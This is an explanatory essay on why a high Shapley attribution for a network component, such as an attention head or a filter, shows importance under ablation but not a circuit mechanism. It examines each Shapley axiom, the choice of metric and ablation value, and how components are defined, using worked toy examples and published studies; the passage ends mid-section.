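# Why a high Shapley attribution does not identify a circuit mechanism

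## What a Shapley score says and what a mechanism claim says

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a long series of small parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those parts produce the network's behavior. Researchers make two kinds of statement about a part. They may score how much the network's performance depends on it, often using the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. Or they may describe a mechanism, which means what the part computes and how other parts use the result. The two kinds of statement rest on different evidence, so a high score alone does not identify a mechanism.

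### Components, ablation and the coalition table

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can remove on its own. In a simple network, this is usually a neuron. Image networks usually use convolutional filters as components, which are small pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole picture. Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Some transformers split the feed-forward block into several experts and use a router to send each piece of text to a few of them.

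Removal here means ablation. The experimenter runs the network as usual but replaces one component's output with a fixed or uninformative value, which may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. The choice of value affects the results. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, zeros often give noisy results because they can cause disruptions that never arise in normal running. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used a filter's mean output over a set of validation images, which blocks the information passing through the filter but keeps the average level of the signal. They did not retrain the network after each removal, since that would have taken far too much computation. Their measurements therefore describe a trained network with parts removed, which may behave quite differently from a network trained without those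 parts.

The experimenter also needs a metric, a single number for judging the output, such as accuracy on a test set or the difference between two logits. Logits are the raw scores a network gives to possible answers before converting them into probabilities.

A coalition is a set of components that the experimenter leaves intact while ablating all the others. The coalition table, written $v$, lists the metric's value for every coalition. With $n$ components, the table has $2^n$ entries, which means four entries for two components, 1,024 for ten, and about $10^{77}$ for 256.

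### The Shapley value of two heads

Suppose a network has two attention heads of interest, A and B, and the metric is a logit difference. The coalition table then has four entries: neither head, A alone, B alone, and both.

| Heads left intact | Metric |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 6 |

We start with both heads ablated and restore them one at a time, in either of two possible orders. The change in the metric when we restore a head is its marginal contribution to the coalition already in place.

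| Order of restoration | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 2 | 4 |
| B, then A | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The averages are the Shapley values, so A scores 4 and B scores 2. For any number of components the rule is the same:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the components, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before component $i$ in that order. Many orders put the same set in front of $i$, and collecting them gives an equivalent formula over subsets of $N$, the set of all components:

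$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$.

Two heads are too few to show how these weights work. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 therefore adds 7 to the empty coalition, 7 to player 2, 7 to player 3, and only 2 to players 2 and 3 together. Weighting these contributions by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives player 1 a Shapley value of 32/6, or about 5.3. Averaging player 1's contribution over all six orders gives the same figure.

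The Shapley value gives each coalition size, from zero to $n-1$, the same total weight of $1/n$. A component's removal drop, its effect on the otherwise intact network, is a single marginal contribution with weight $1/n$. So is its solo gain, the improvement it brings when everything else is ablated. With two heads, these are the only marginal contributions, so A's Shapley value is 4, the average of its removal drop of 6 and its solo gain of 2. With 256 components, they make up less than one per cent of the weight, and the rest comes from partly ablated networks that nobody runs in practice.

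Shapley derived his value from four conditions on how to divide a total, usually called axioms:

- Dummy: a component that changes the metric in no coalition scores zero.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them score the same.
- Efficiency: the scores of all components add up to the metric with everything intact, minus the metric with everything ablated.
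- Additivity: if a metric is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores on those two.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four. Game theorists normally assume that the empty coalition has a value of zero, as do Rozemberczki and colleagues. A fully ablated classifier may still classify some inputs correctly by chance, so the efficiency line above subtracts a baseline. In the example the baseline is zero, and 4 + 2 = 6.

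### Why not simply remove one part at a time

Removing one component at a time and measuring the drop in the metric takes one extra measurement per component, while the full table takes exponentially many. But because components interact, these drops may not add up to the total effect. In the example, removing A lowers the metric by 6 and removing B lowers it by 4, which adds up to 10, though removing both lowers it by only 6. Solo gains add up to too little, with 2 for A and 0 for B. The discrepancy comes from 4 points that appear only when both heads are intact. Removal drops count those points for both heads, solo gains count them for neither, and the Shapley value gives each head half.

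*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, using paths through a toy network instead of its components. The network computes $a + b - ab$. When both inputs equal 1, the output is 1, but the effects of removing each path in turn add up to 0, and the effects of keeping each path alone add up to 2. The Shapley values necessarily add up to the output, 1.

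Interaction can also hide a component completely. When an experimenter ablates one head in a language model, other heads often compensate, and Liu and colleagues point out that a head with a large direct contribution can then have a net effect close to zero. A Shapley value also includes coalitions without the substitutes, so it may detect such a head. Ghorbani and Zou illustrate this kind of problem with a pair of neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, but do harm when only one is present.

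The approach does find parts that networks depend on. Ghorbani and Zou estimated scores for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by sampling random orders of the filters, because exact scores were infeasible to compute. Ablating the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top twenty cut it to 8%. Ablating twenty randomly chosen filters made no difference.

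Later work has scored more kinds of components. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored neurons, filters and all 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of a single attention head among three channels: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it passes on. Three channels make only eight coalitions, so the paper can use an exact formula.

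### Circuits and roles

A mechanism claim needs terms that the coalition table lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components, or patterns in their activity, and its edges are the connections along which information flows. Under the usual test, given in *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a circuit is faithful if the model still performs the behaviour after the experimenter replaces all activity outside the circuit. The same paper calls faithfulness "only a starting point", because a faithful circuit may contain unnecessary parts and the test does not show how the other parts work together.

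A component's role is what it computes and how later components use the result, described as a step in an algorithm. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask for an account of both what activates a component and what its activation does downstream.

The best-known example of a role in language models is the induction head, which Barez and colleagues explain with the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for words and the right continuation is C. A head in an early layer copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of C also carries the information that the previous word was B. At the final B, a head in a later layer finds the position with that information and predicts the word there. This account specifies the variable each head handles and how the heads are connected. It also yields testable predictions,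 for instance that the later head should fail if the early head's output is taken from a different sentence.

### Three claims of rising strength

With these terms in place, "head A is important for this task" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that A matters to the metric. A's Shapley value is defined as the average change in the metric when A is restored, so a value of 4 supports this importance claim directly and leaves only questions about measurement open.

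A stronger claim is that A belongs to the circuit for the behaviour. A ranking gives limited support for this claim because it scores components but not the connections between them. It also doesn't show how well the top-ranked components perform as a group. In the three-player game above, the scores of players 2 and 3 sum to about 19.7, but the coalition table shows that together they earn 23. Nor does a high score establish specificity, which Barez and colleagues list with necessity and sufficiency as a requirement for causal claims. A head that every task depends on will score high on this task too, even if it does nothing specific to it. Even careful work leaves the boundary of a circuit somewhat imprecise. According to the same survey, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

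The strongest claim is that A plays a stated role. The two-head example shows that no Shapley value can establish this, because two quite different networks produce the same table.

In one network, A picks out the answer and adds 2 to the logit difference by itself. B, in a later layer, amplifies A's output and adds another 4. Without A, B adds 0.

In the other network, B is in the earlier layer and marks a position in the text. The mark alone does not affect the output. A is in the later layer and adds 2 to the output without the mark, or 6 when it uses the mark.

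Both networks give 0, 2, 0 and 6. Their Shapley values, removal drops and solo gains are therefore identical, and no calculation from the table can distinguish them. Yet A is the source of the answer in one network and depends on B's signal in the other.

An experimenter who knows which layer each head is in can rule out one of the two stories, but that knowledge comes from the architecture, not from the score. It also does not show what the heads compute. If A comes first, it may pick out the person's name that answers the question, or it may pick out the most recent capitalised word. On test sentences where these are the same word, both computations give the same table.

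*Unboxing the Black Box* makes much the same distinction when it describes ablation as a way to measure the causal importance of components rather than the causal relations between them. Sharkey and colleagues treat any description of a component's role as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and they regret how commonly the field has presented such hypotheses as conclusions. A high Shapley score is a good reason to form a hypothesis about a component, but testing that hypothesis requires a different experiment.

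Here, a "stronger" claim is one that requires more evidence, and it does not necessarily imply the weaker ones. For example, a head can have a definite role in a circuit and still have a Shapley score near zero if it helps in some coalitions and hurts about as much in others.

The checks on what a Shapley ranking shows have a natural order. The first is to work out what the axioms guarantee, which takes no new experiment. The second is to see which metric, inputs, and ablation value were used, and how many orders were sampled. The third is to measure removal drops and solo gains for the top components, which show whether the network needs them and whether they can do anything alone. A component's role is worth testing only after these checks, by running the network on one input while the component takes the value it had on another, and by asking whether the results match those of a simpler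 algorithm. Role tests take the most work and are the easiest for researchers to skip, so it helps to compare a new ranking with cases where independent evidence shows what a high-scoring component does, such as the case of one expert in Mixtral.

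## What each axiom allows you to conclude

The four axioms constrain the scoring rule, which satisfies them whatever network it scores. They are a large part of the Shapley value's appeal, and people often cite them as a reason to trust what the scores seem to show. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, call the guarantees "axioms of faithful interpretation". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a model's output among its inputs, counts the axioms' generality in their favour, because the claim that a method satisfies an axiom is a theorem about the method and holds for any dataset or architecture. For the same reason, you cannot use the fact that an axiom holds to distinguish one network from another. Dummy and symmetry are also conditional statements, and it is easy to mistake them for their converses.

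### Dummy and zero scores

Under the dummy axiom, a component that does nothing scores zero. But a head that scores zero may still do something, as both of the following pairs show.

| Components left intact | Clashing pair | Matched pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

In the clashing pair, either component produces the answer alone, but together they cancel out. A adds 1 to the empty coalition and subtracts 1 when B is already there, so its average contribution is zero, and so is B's. But removing either one from the intact network would raise the metric from 0 to 1.

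Ghorbani and Zou use the matched pair to show how the Shapley formula takes interactions into account. The formula includes all four cases, but each neuron's contributions are −1 and +1, so both score zero and would rank level with neurons that do nothing.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a separate property, sensitivity, which requires that a feature that changes the prediction receive a nonzero score. The Shapley value does not satisfy sensitivity in this broad form, as both pairs show.

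Ethayarajh and Jurafsky nevertheless use dummy in reverse. They study attention flow, a method that treats a model's attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much can flow through each token, or piece of text. If a token has zero flow in one layer but some flow in the layer before, they conclude that the model has already extracted all the token's information about the label. Dummy alone doesn't support that conclusion. A zero score does imply zero contribution in their game, because each token in a layer adds the same amount to whichever coalition it joins. Few ablation experiments have this property. Even in their game, the metric is total flow, so a conclusion about information needs a further argument.

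Extra assumptions can make the reverse inference valid. If restoring a component never lowers the metric, a zero average means that it contributes nothing to any coalition, since every coalition has a positive weight. *MinShap* (2026), which adapts the Shapley value to detect redundant features, uses a different assumption called null monotonicity, under which a component that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing it. According to the paper, this is most plausible for modules that behave almost independently under ablation, and redundancy or nonlinear interaction may break it. Head B from the two-head example breaks it, because B adds nothing alone but adds 4 once A is in place.

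There is some evidence that real attention heads interact in this way. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports the metric for all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was indirect object identification, such as completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiments used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. Some heads had little effect when patched individually but contributed substantially in pairs. One head had a patching effect of −0.02 and a score of +0.46 on the paper's measure of synergy. Patching one head at a time is not the same as computing a Shapley value, so these heads need not have Shapley values near zero. The ten heads also came from a known circuit, so the results don't show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

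### What a positive score proves

A positive score does support one firm conclusion. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it:

$$\max_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]\;\ge\;\phi_i$$

If a head scores 4, it adds 4 or more to at least one coalition. For head A in the two-head example, that coalition is B alone, to which A adds 6. This holds regardless of how the components interact. Similarly, a component that scores −2 must lower the metric by at least 2 when added to some coalition. If the score is estimated from sampled orders, at least one measured contribution must be as large as the estimate, and the experimenter can look up which coalition produced it.

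You can conclude slightly more when the metric is bounded. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so adding a component to a coalition can raise it by at most 1. If a component raises accuracy in a fraction $p$ of the orders, its average contribution is at most $p$. A score of 0.3 therefore means that the component helps in at least 30% of the orders. This bound is of little use in a large network, where individual scores are tiny. When an accuracy of 74% is divided among 17,216 filters, the average score is about 0.00004.

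A positive Shapley value may come from a coalition that is of no interest. Suppose the metric is 0 without heads A and B, 3 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 1 with both. A adds 3 when B is absent and subtracts 1 when B is present, so its Shapley value is the average, +1. That positive score comes entirely from the case where B is absent. Removing A from the intact network would improve the metric from 1 to 2.

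### Symmetry and equal scores

Symmetry gives equal scores to components that are interchangeable in the coalition table, but equal scores do not imply that two components do the same kind of work.

Suppose a network outputs $g \times x$, where $x$ is the right answer (+1 for some inputs and −1 for others) and $g$ is 1 for every input. The metric is the output multiplied by the right answer, so it is 1 when the network is correct and 0 when the network gives no answer. Zero-ablating either component makes the output 0. The metric is therefore 1 with both components and 0 for every other coalition, so each component has a Shapley value of 1/2.

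Only $x$ holds any information about the input. The other component, $g$, works like a switch that is always on. Someone who took the equal scores as evidence that both components represent the answer would be wrong about $g$. Symmetry forces the equal split because exchanging $g$ and $x$ leaves the coalition table unchanged, even though it would matter a great deal to a description of the network. (Under mean ablation, $g$ would score zero, because its mean is the value it always has.)

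Multiplication of this kind is common in transformers. For instance, an attention head multiplies the information from each position by a weight that determines how much of it gets through.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) proves a more general result for input features. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average zero, every feature receives $1/d$ of the output, whatever its value. For example, if three features have values of 10, 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 1 and each feature receives a third. I think equal shares are a fair way to divide credit, since the product needs every factor, but they don't help someone who wants to know which component holds the answer.

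Equal scores are also weak evidence of how components combine. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* is a post about how the numbers in a language model's written reasoning affect one another. It considers a model that takes a majority vote among three values in the text. Changing one value barely affects the result, so a test that changes one at a time would miss all three. The Shapley value does detect them, giving each 1/3. But each factor in a product of three also gets 1/3 under zero ablation, even though the product needs all three factors and the vote needs only two agreeing values. The post warns that the scores may not correspond to how information actually flows inside the model.

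### Efficiency and percentage shares

Efficiency means that the scores sum to the difference in the metric between the intact and the fully ablated network. When components are restored one at a time, each intermediate value of the metric enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain. This is true of every order of restoration, and therefore of the average, regardless of what the components do.

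A researcher can thus always turn scores into shares that add up to 100%. In the two-head example, A scores 4 out of a total of 6, so the researcher could report that A accounts for 67% of the behaviour. But removing A loses 100% of the metric, and A alone achieves only 33% of it. The 67% is the average of those two results, and neither experiment would produce it. Shares can be even more misleading. In the game where the metric is 3 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 1 with both, A's share is 100%, yet the network works better without A.

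Shares also depend on what the experimenter counts as one component. Kumar and colleagues make this point with a duplicated input feature, and their arithmetic applies equally to heads. Suppose that B in the two-head example is really a pair of identical heads, B1 and B2, either of which is enough. If the experimenter always ablates the pair together, A scores 4 and the pair scores 2. If B1 and B2 count as separate components, A comes first in one third of the orders and adds 2, and in the other two thirds it adds 6:

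$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 \approx 4.67$$

B1 and B2 then score about 0.67 each. A's share has risen from 67% to 78%, though the network is the same. Kumar and colleagues worry that two discrimination audits of the same model could give different numbers because one includes both a sensitive feature and a perfect proxy for it, while the other includes only one of them.

It is still fine to use shares as a convention. *Circuit Fingerprints*, the paper on attention channels described earlier, uses them to weight a head's query, key and value when adding up the importance of its connections, where the alternative was to choose the weights arbitrarily. The sum property ensures that the three parts add up to the head's total importance. But a 50% share for the value channel is not evidence that half of the head's computation happens there.

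Efficiency can also be used to check the measurements. *llmSHAP* (2025), which attributes a language model's response to parts of its prompt, proves that efficiency holds when the same coalition always gives the same value. The method ensures this by storing and reusing the model's outputs. If an experimenter draws a new response each time, the intermediate values may not cancel, so efficiency is no longer guaranteed. One of the paper's shortcut methods violates both efficiency and symmetry. It is therefore reasonable to suspect noise or an approximation when scores fail to add up, but a correct sum does not support any claim about what the components do.

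### Additivity and averages over prompts

Because of additivity, a researcher can add up scores from separate metrics. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that use the same medical model but cannot share their patients' data. Each hospital can compute the scores on its own data, and someone else can then combine them. For the same reason, a researcher can average scores over thousands of prompts.

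A component's average score may not describe what it does on a typical prompt. Suppose a head scores +3 on one kind of prompt and −1 on another. If the two kinds are equally common, its average score is +1, so it looks mildly helpful even though it is very helpful on half the prompts and harmful on the other half. If the first kind made up only a quarter of the prompts, the average would be 0, with no change in the head.

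The same can happen when a researcher combines two metrics into one. Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters in Inception-v3 that make the network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes made to an image so that the network misclassifies it. Their metric was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on ordinary images. By additivity, a filter's score on this metric is its score for attack success minus its score for ordinary accuracy. A filter could therefore score high because it helps the attack, or only because it harms ordinary classification.

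Ghorbani and Zou also measured the two quantities separately. When they removed the 16 highest-scoring filters, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. So as a group, those filters helped both the attack and, to some extent, ordinary accuracy, which the combined score could not have shown.

Additivity also explains why A outranks B in the two-head example. A split of 3 and 3 would satisfy dummy, symmetry and efficiency just as well as 4 and 2. To get 4 and 2, we have to write the table as the sum of two simpler ones:

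| Heads left intact | A's separate effect | Joint effect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In the table of A's separate effect, B is a dummy, so A receives both points. In the table of the joint effect, A and B are symmetric and receive 2 points each. Additivity requires us to add these results, which gives A 4 points and B 2. The gap between the heads therefore depends on additivity, and the two tables need not correspond to separate processes in the network.

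Kumar and colleagues regard additivity as the weakest of the axioms, and they quote a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient". They accept that it gives sensible results for additive models. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by its difference from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, which most people would accept as a measure of importance. Similarly, if each component of a network adds a fixed amount to the metric, a component's Shapley value equals both the drop in the metric when it is removed and the gain when it is added alone. Kumar and colleagues see no comparable justification when components interact strongly.

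### Do the criticisms of feature attribution apply to components?

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly to using the Shapley value as an explanation. They write about input features, such as a loan applicant's income, so it isn't obvious how much of their argument applies to the components of a network.

Their first objection concerns what it means for a feature to be absent. Estimating the missing features from those present can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Filling them in independently can produce impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, independent values will almost certainly break that relationship. The explanation then depends on how the model treats inputs unlike any in its training data.

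The first of these difficulties largely disappears for components, because an experimenter can ablate a head directly without having to infer its output from that of other heads. A head that makes no difference under ablation scores zero, however closely its activity correlates with that of an important head. The second difficulty remains, since most coalitions put the network into states that never occurred in training.

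One proposed remedy for input features is to fill in missing ones with realistic values, though Kumar and colleagues object that this requires much additional modelling. Another, by Frye and colleagues, gives up symmetry and averages only over orders consistent with known causal relationships, for instance by placing causes before their effects. Kumar and colleagues reply that the scores then depend heavily on how much the researcher already knows.

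This second remedy looks more promising for components, because a network's layers determine much of the causal order. In the first of the two networks that share the table 0, 2, 0 and 6, A comes earlier and B amplifies its output. The only permitted order is A then B, which gives A 2 points and B 4. In the second, B comes earlier and leaves a mark that A uses. The only permitted order is B then A, which gives A all 6 points and B none. The scores now differ, but only because of the layer order, which the experimenter already knew. B also scores zero in the second network even though A depends on it for 4 of its 6 points.

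They also object that a score is a poor guide to what to change. In their example, a model has a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, while the average output is 0, so the input's score is +2. The output is already at its maximum there, so any change to $x$ would lower it, even though the positive score could suggest that a larger $x$ would raise it.

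*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about this sort of failure. Its theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, properties that correspond closely to efficiency and additivity. For a model that is a sum of functions of single features, these methods score each feature as its function's value at the actual input minus that function's average over a set of baseline inputs.

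The score therefore gives no information about the shape of the function near the actual input. We could make the function rise, fall or stay flat there, then adjust it further away until the average, and hence the score, is the same in all three cases. The theorem requires some baseline inputs to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of models to be flexible enough for such adjustments, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, a test that uses only the score to detect a local effect can do no better than random guessing in the worst case.

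This result is strong, but it only concerns small changes around the actual input. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that scores are uninformative about a typical trained network. Nor does it apply to the effects of removing a feature, because the counterexamples are additive models, where a feature's score is exactly the effect of replacing that feature with its baseline values.

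The reasoning behind the theorem applies to attention heads and neurons, although the theorem does not directly cover them. A coalition table records only what happens when a head has its normal output or its ablated value, so two networks can agree on every entry and still respond differently when the head's output becomes 10% stronger. A high Shapley score is therefore evidence about removing the head and should not be used as evidence that amplifying it would improve the metric. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To test a claim about amplification, one would increase the head's output by 10% and measure the metric again, which takes far fewer runs than estimating a Shapley value.

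## Checking what the score was measured on

A Shapley value depends entirely on the coalition table, and the experimenter decides how to fill in that table. Changing the metric, the prompts, the replacement value or the list of components usually changes the scores for the same network. So it helps to know exactly what the researchers measured before interpreting a high score.

### Whose output is it?

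The most basic check is whether the metric is an output of the network. Several papers from 2026 report Shapley values for attention heads, but those values explain a separate, much smaller model.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of language models for code, as it filled in missing pieces of Java programs. They sorted each head's attention patterns into clusters, then trained a classifier to predict from these clusters whether StarCoder2 had completed the code correctly. Finally, they applied SHAP, a widely used method of computing Shapley values for a model's inputs, to the classifier. Half the completions were correct, and the classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

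In this game, leaving out a head means the classifier gets no information about it, but the head keeps running in StarCoder2. A head can therefore score high without affecting the completion. Suppose a head attends in an unusual way to code full of rare names, and StarCoder2 makes more mistakes on such code. The classifier can then use the head's attention to predict mistakes, even if ablating the head would not change the completion.

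Katzy and colleagues also zeroed heads in StarCoder2 itself. Accuracy rose when they zeroed a few heads with the most positive SHAP values, which the classifier associated with correct completions, but it also rose when they zeroed a few with the most negative values. The sign of a head's score therefore did not predict whether removing it would help. The scores still carried some information, because accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed a few hundred heads with extreme scores but declined gradually when they removed random heads or heads with scores near zero. They needed the zeroing experiment to establish this, and they acknowledge that their method does not reveal detailed mechanisms.

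Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, computed SHAP values for a similar classifier, a logistic regression that uses how widely each head spreads its attention to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Heads in the middle layers had the largest values. On questions like those it was trained on, the classifier ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 87% of the time. On other datasets, it did no better than a plain average over all heads. This suggests that the weights on individual heads, which the SHAP values describe, are largely specific to the training dataset.

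*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also considers SHAP values for selecting the heads used by a classifier that predicts hallucinations. Both classifiers use a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero. If two heads provide the same information, one may get a coefficient of zero, so even a low score is hard to interpret. These scores can help someone decide which heads to monitor, but they don't show which heads cause the errors.

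A Shapley-style score can also be computed without the model's outputs. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, defines a coalition's value as the joint entropy of the positions that its heads attend to most, which measures how much those positions vary between inputs. This calculation uses neither ablation nor the model's predictions.

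There is also a problem with the formula. It keeps only terms for single heads and pairs, and it adds half of the information each pair shares, although the paper's general definition subtracts shared information. If two heads always attend to the same position, and that position is equally likely to be either of two, then each head has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the pair. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 and 1/2, but the formula gives 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 3 instead of 1.

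Even so, pruning by this score beat random pruning when Bouchaffra removed 20% of GPT-2's heads. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random pruning. This pruning result, unlike the entropy table, is evidence about GPT-2's output.

### The metric's units and reference point

Even when the metric comes from the network, its units affect the attribution. The two-head example used a logit difference, with values of 0, 2, 0 and 6 for neither head, A, B and both. If there are only two possible answers, these correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.998 for the right answer. A's Shapley value is then about 0.44 and B's is about 0.06, so A's share of the total rises from 67% to 88%. B's contribution shrinks because A alone already raises the probability to 0.88, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

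The researcher must also choose what to compare the output with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure how far ablation moves the predictions from those of the intact model. They note that a common alternative is to compare predictions with the correct labels. A head that pushes the network towards a wrong answer scores positively on the first metric, because removing it changes the prediction, and negatively on the second, because removing it corrects a mistake.

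### The replacement value

The replacement value can change the scores just as much. In the network that outputs $g \times x$, where $g$ is always 1 and $x$ is the right answer (+1 or −1), both components scored 1/2 under zero ablation. If the two answers are equally common and the experimenter uses mean ablation instead, $g$ is replaced by its mean of 1, which changes nothing, while $x$ is replaced by its mean of 0, which removes the answer.

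| Components left intact | Metric, zero ablation | Metric, mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $g$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ | 0 | 1 |
| $g$ and $x$ | 1 | 1 |

Under mean ablation, $x$ adds 1 whether or not $g$ is intact, and $g$ never adds anything. So $x$ scores 1 and $g$ scores 0.

The mix of prompts now matters too. If +1 is the right answer on three quarters of the prompts, the mean of $x$ is 0.5. Ablating $x$ then makes the output 0.5 on every prompt, so the metric is 0.5 on three quarters of them and −0.5 on the rest, or 0.25 on average. The score of $x$ falls to 0.75, though the network has not changed.

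Both ablation methods are valid. Zero ablation tests the effect of removing a signal, and it correctly shows that the network needs $g$ to be switched on. Mean ablation tests the effect of stopping a component from varying with the input, which comes closer to testing where in the network the answer is.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct replacement value. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) calls some scores incorrect because of the values used to represent missing inputs. In one example, a function contains the term $-4.52x_8$, and $x_8$ is 0. The paper argues that $x_8$ should score zero, but replacing it with its mean gives a nonzero score. I think the nonzero score is reasonable if the question is how the input differs from an average one.

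*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a neutral value may not exist. In its example, replacing missing features with zero gives different scores for two equivalent linear models that encode gender differently, while replacing them with the mean gives the same scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the ways of representing a missing feature as assumptions that are not interchangeable. These papers are about input features, but the same problem arises for components.

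Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement value matters by ablating individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. For the median component, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

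They explain the difference by distinguishing deletion from spoofing. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing adds misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state that never occurred in training. No constant carries information about the current input, so the extra damage from zeros or means must come from spoofing.

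The order of importance also changed. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt that has different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These results come from ablating one component at a time and are not Shapley values. Optimal ablation would be harder to use in a Shapley calculation, since the least damaging constant for a head may depend on which other heads are intact.

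### The list of components

The previous section showed that a head's share can rise when the experimenter splits another head into two duplicates. The share can also fall if the split produces two parts that are both necessary. Suppose a network needs both of two components, so each scores 1/2. If the experimenter counts one of them as two necessary halves, all three parts are interchangeable in the coalition table, so each scores 1/3. The component left whole drops from 1/2 to 1/3, while the combined score of the two halves rises to 2/3.

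A head's query, key and value channels raise this question in practice. *Circuit Fingerprints* treats the three channels as separate parts. In each coalition, some channels take their values from a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and the others take theirs from a contrasting prompt about Italy. If $S_C$ is the metric when the channels in $C$ use the original prompt, the query's Shapley value is

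$$\phi_Q=\tfrac13[S_Q-S_\emptyset]+\tfrac16[S_{QK}-S_K]+\tfrac16[S_{QV}-S_V]+\tfrac13[S_{QKV}-S_{KV}]$$

The metric measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answers inside the model. It measures only that head's output, and later components may strengthen or cancel its contribution.

On indirect object identification, the paper found that the query dominated in name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and that the key dominated in S-inhibition heads, which help the model avoid the repeated name. These results fit the roles that earlier work had already established by other means. The shares also depend on the contrasting prompt, because a channel that has the same value on both prompts scores zero, even if the head could not work without it.

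Another researcher might reasonably combine the query and key, because together they determine where the head attends. If a head needs all three channels, the value channel scores 1/3 in the three-part game but 1/2 in this two-part version.

The complete coalition table in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* covers ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The other 134 are in the same state in every coalition, so the table cannot show what the ten heads would contribute if the others were in a different state.

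### Networks with most components ablated

A Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so about half the weight falls on networks with fewer than half of the other components intact, and about a tenth on networks with fewer than 10% intact.

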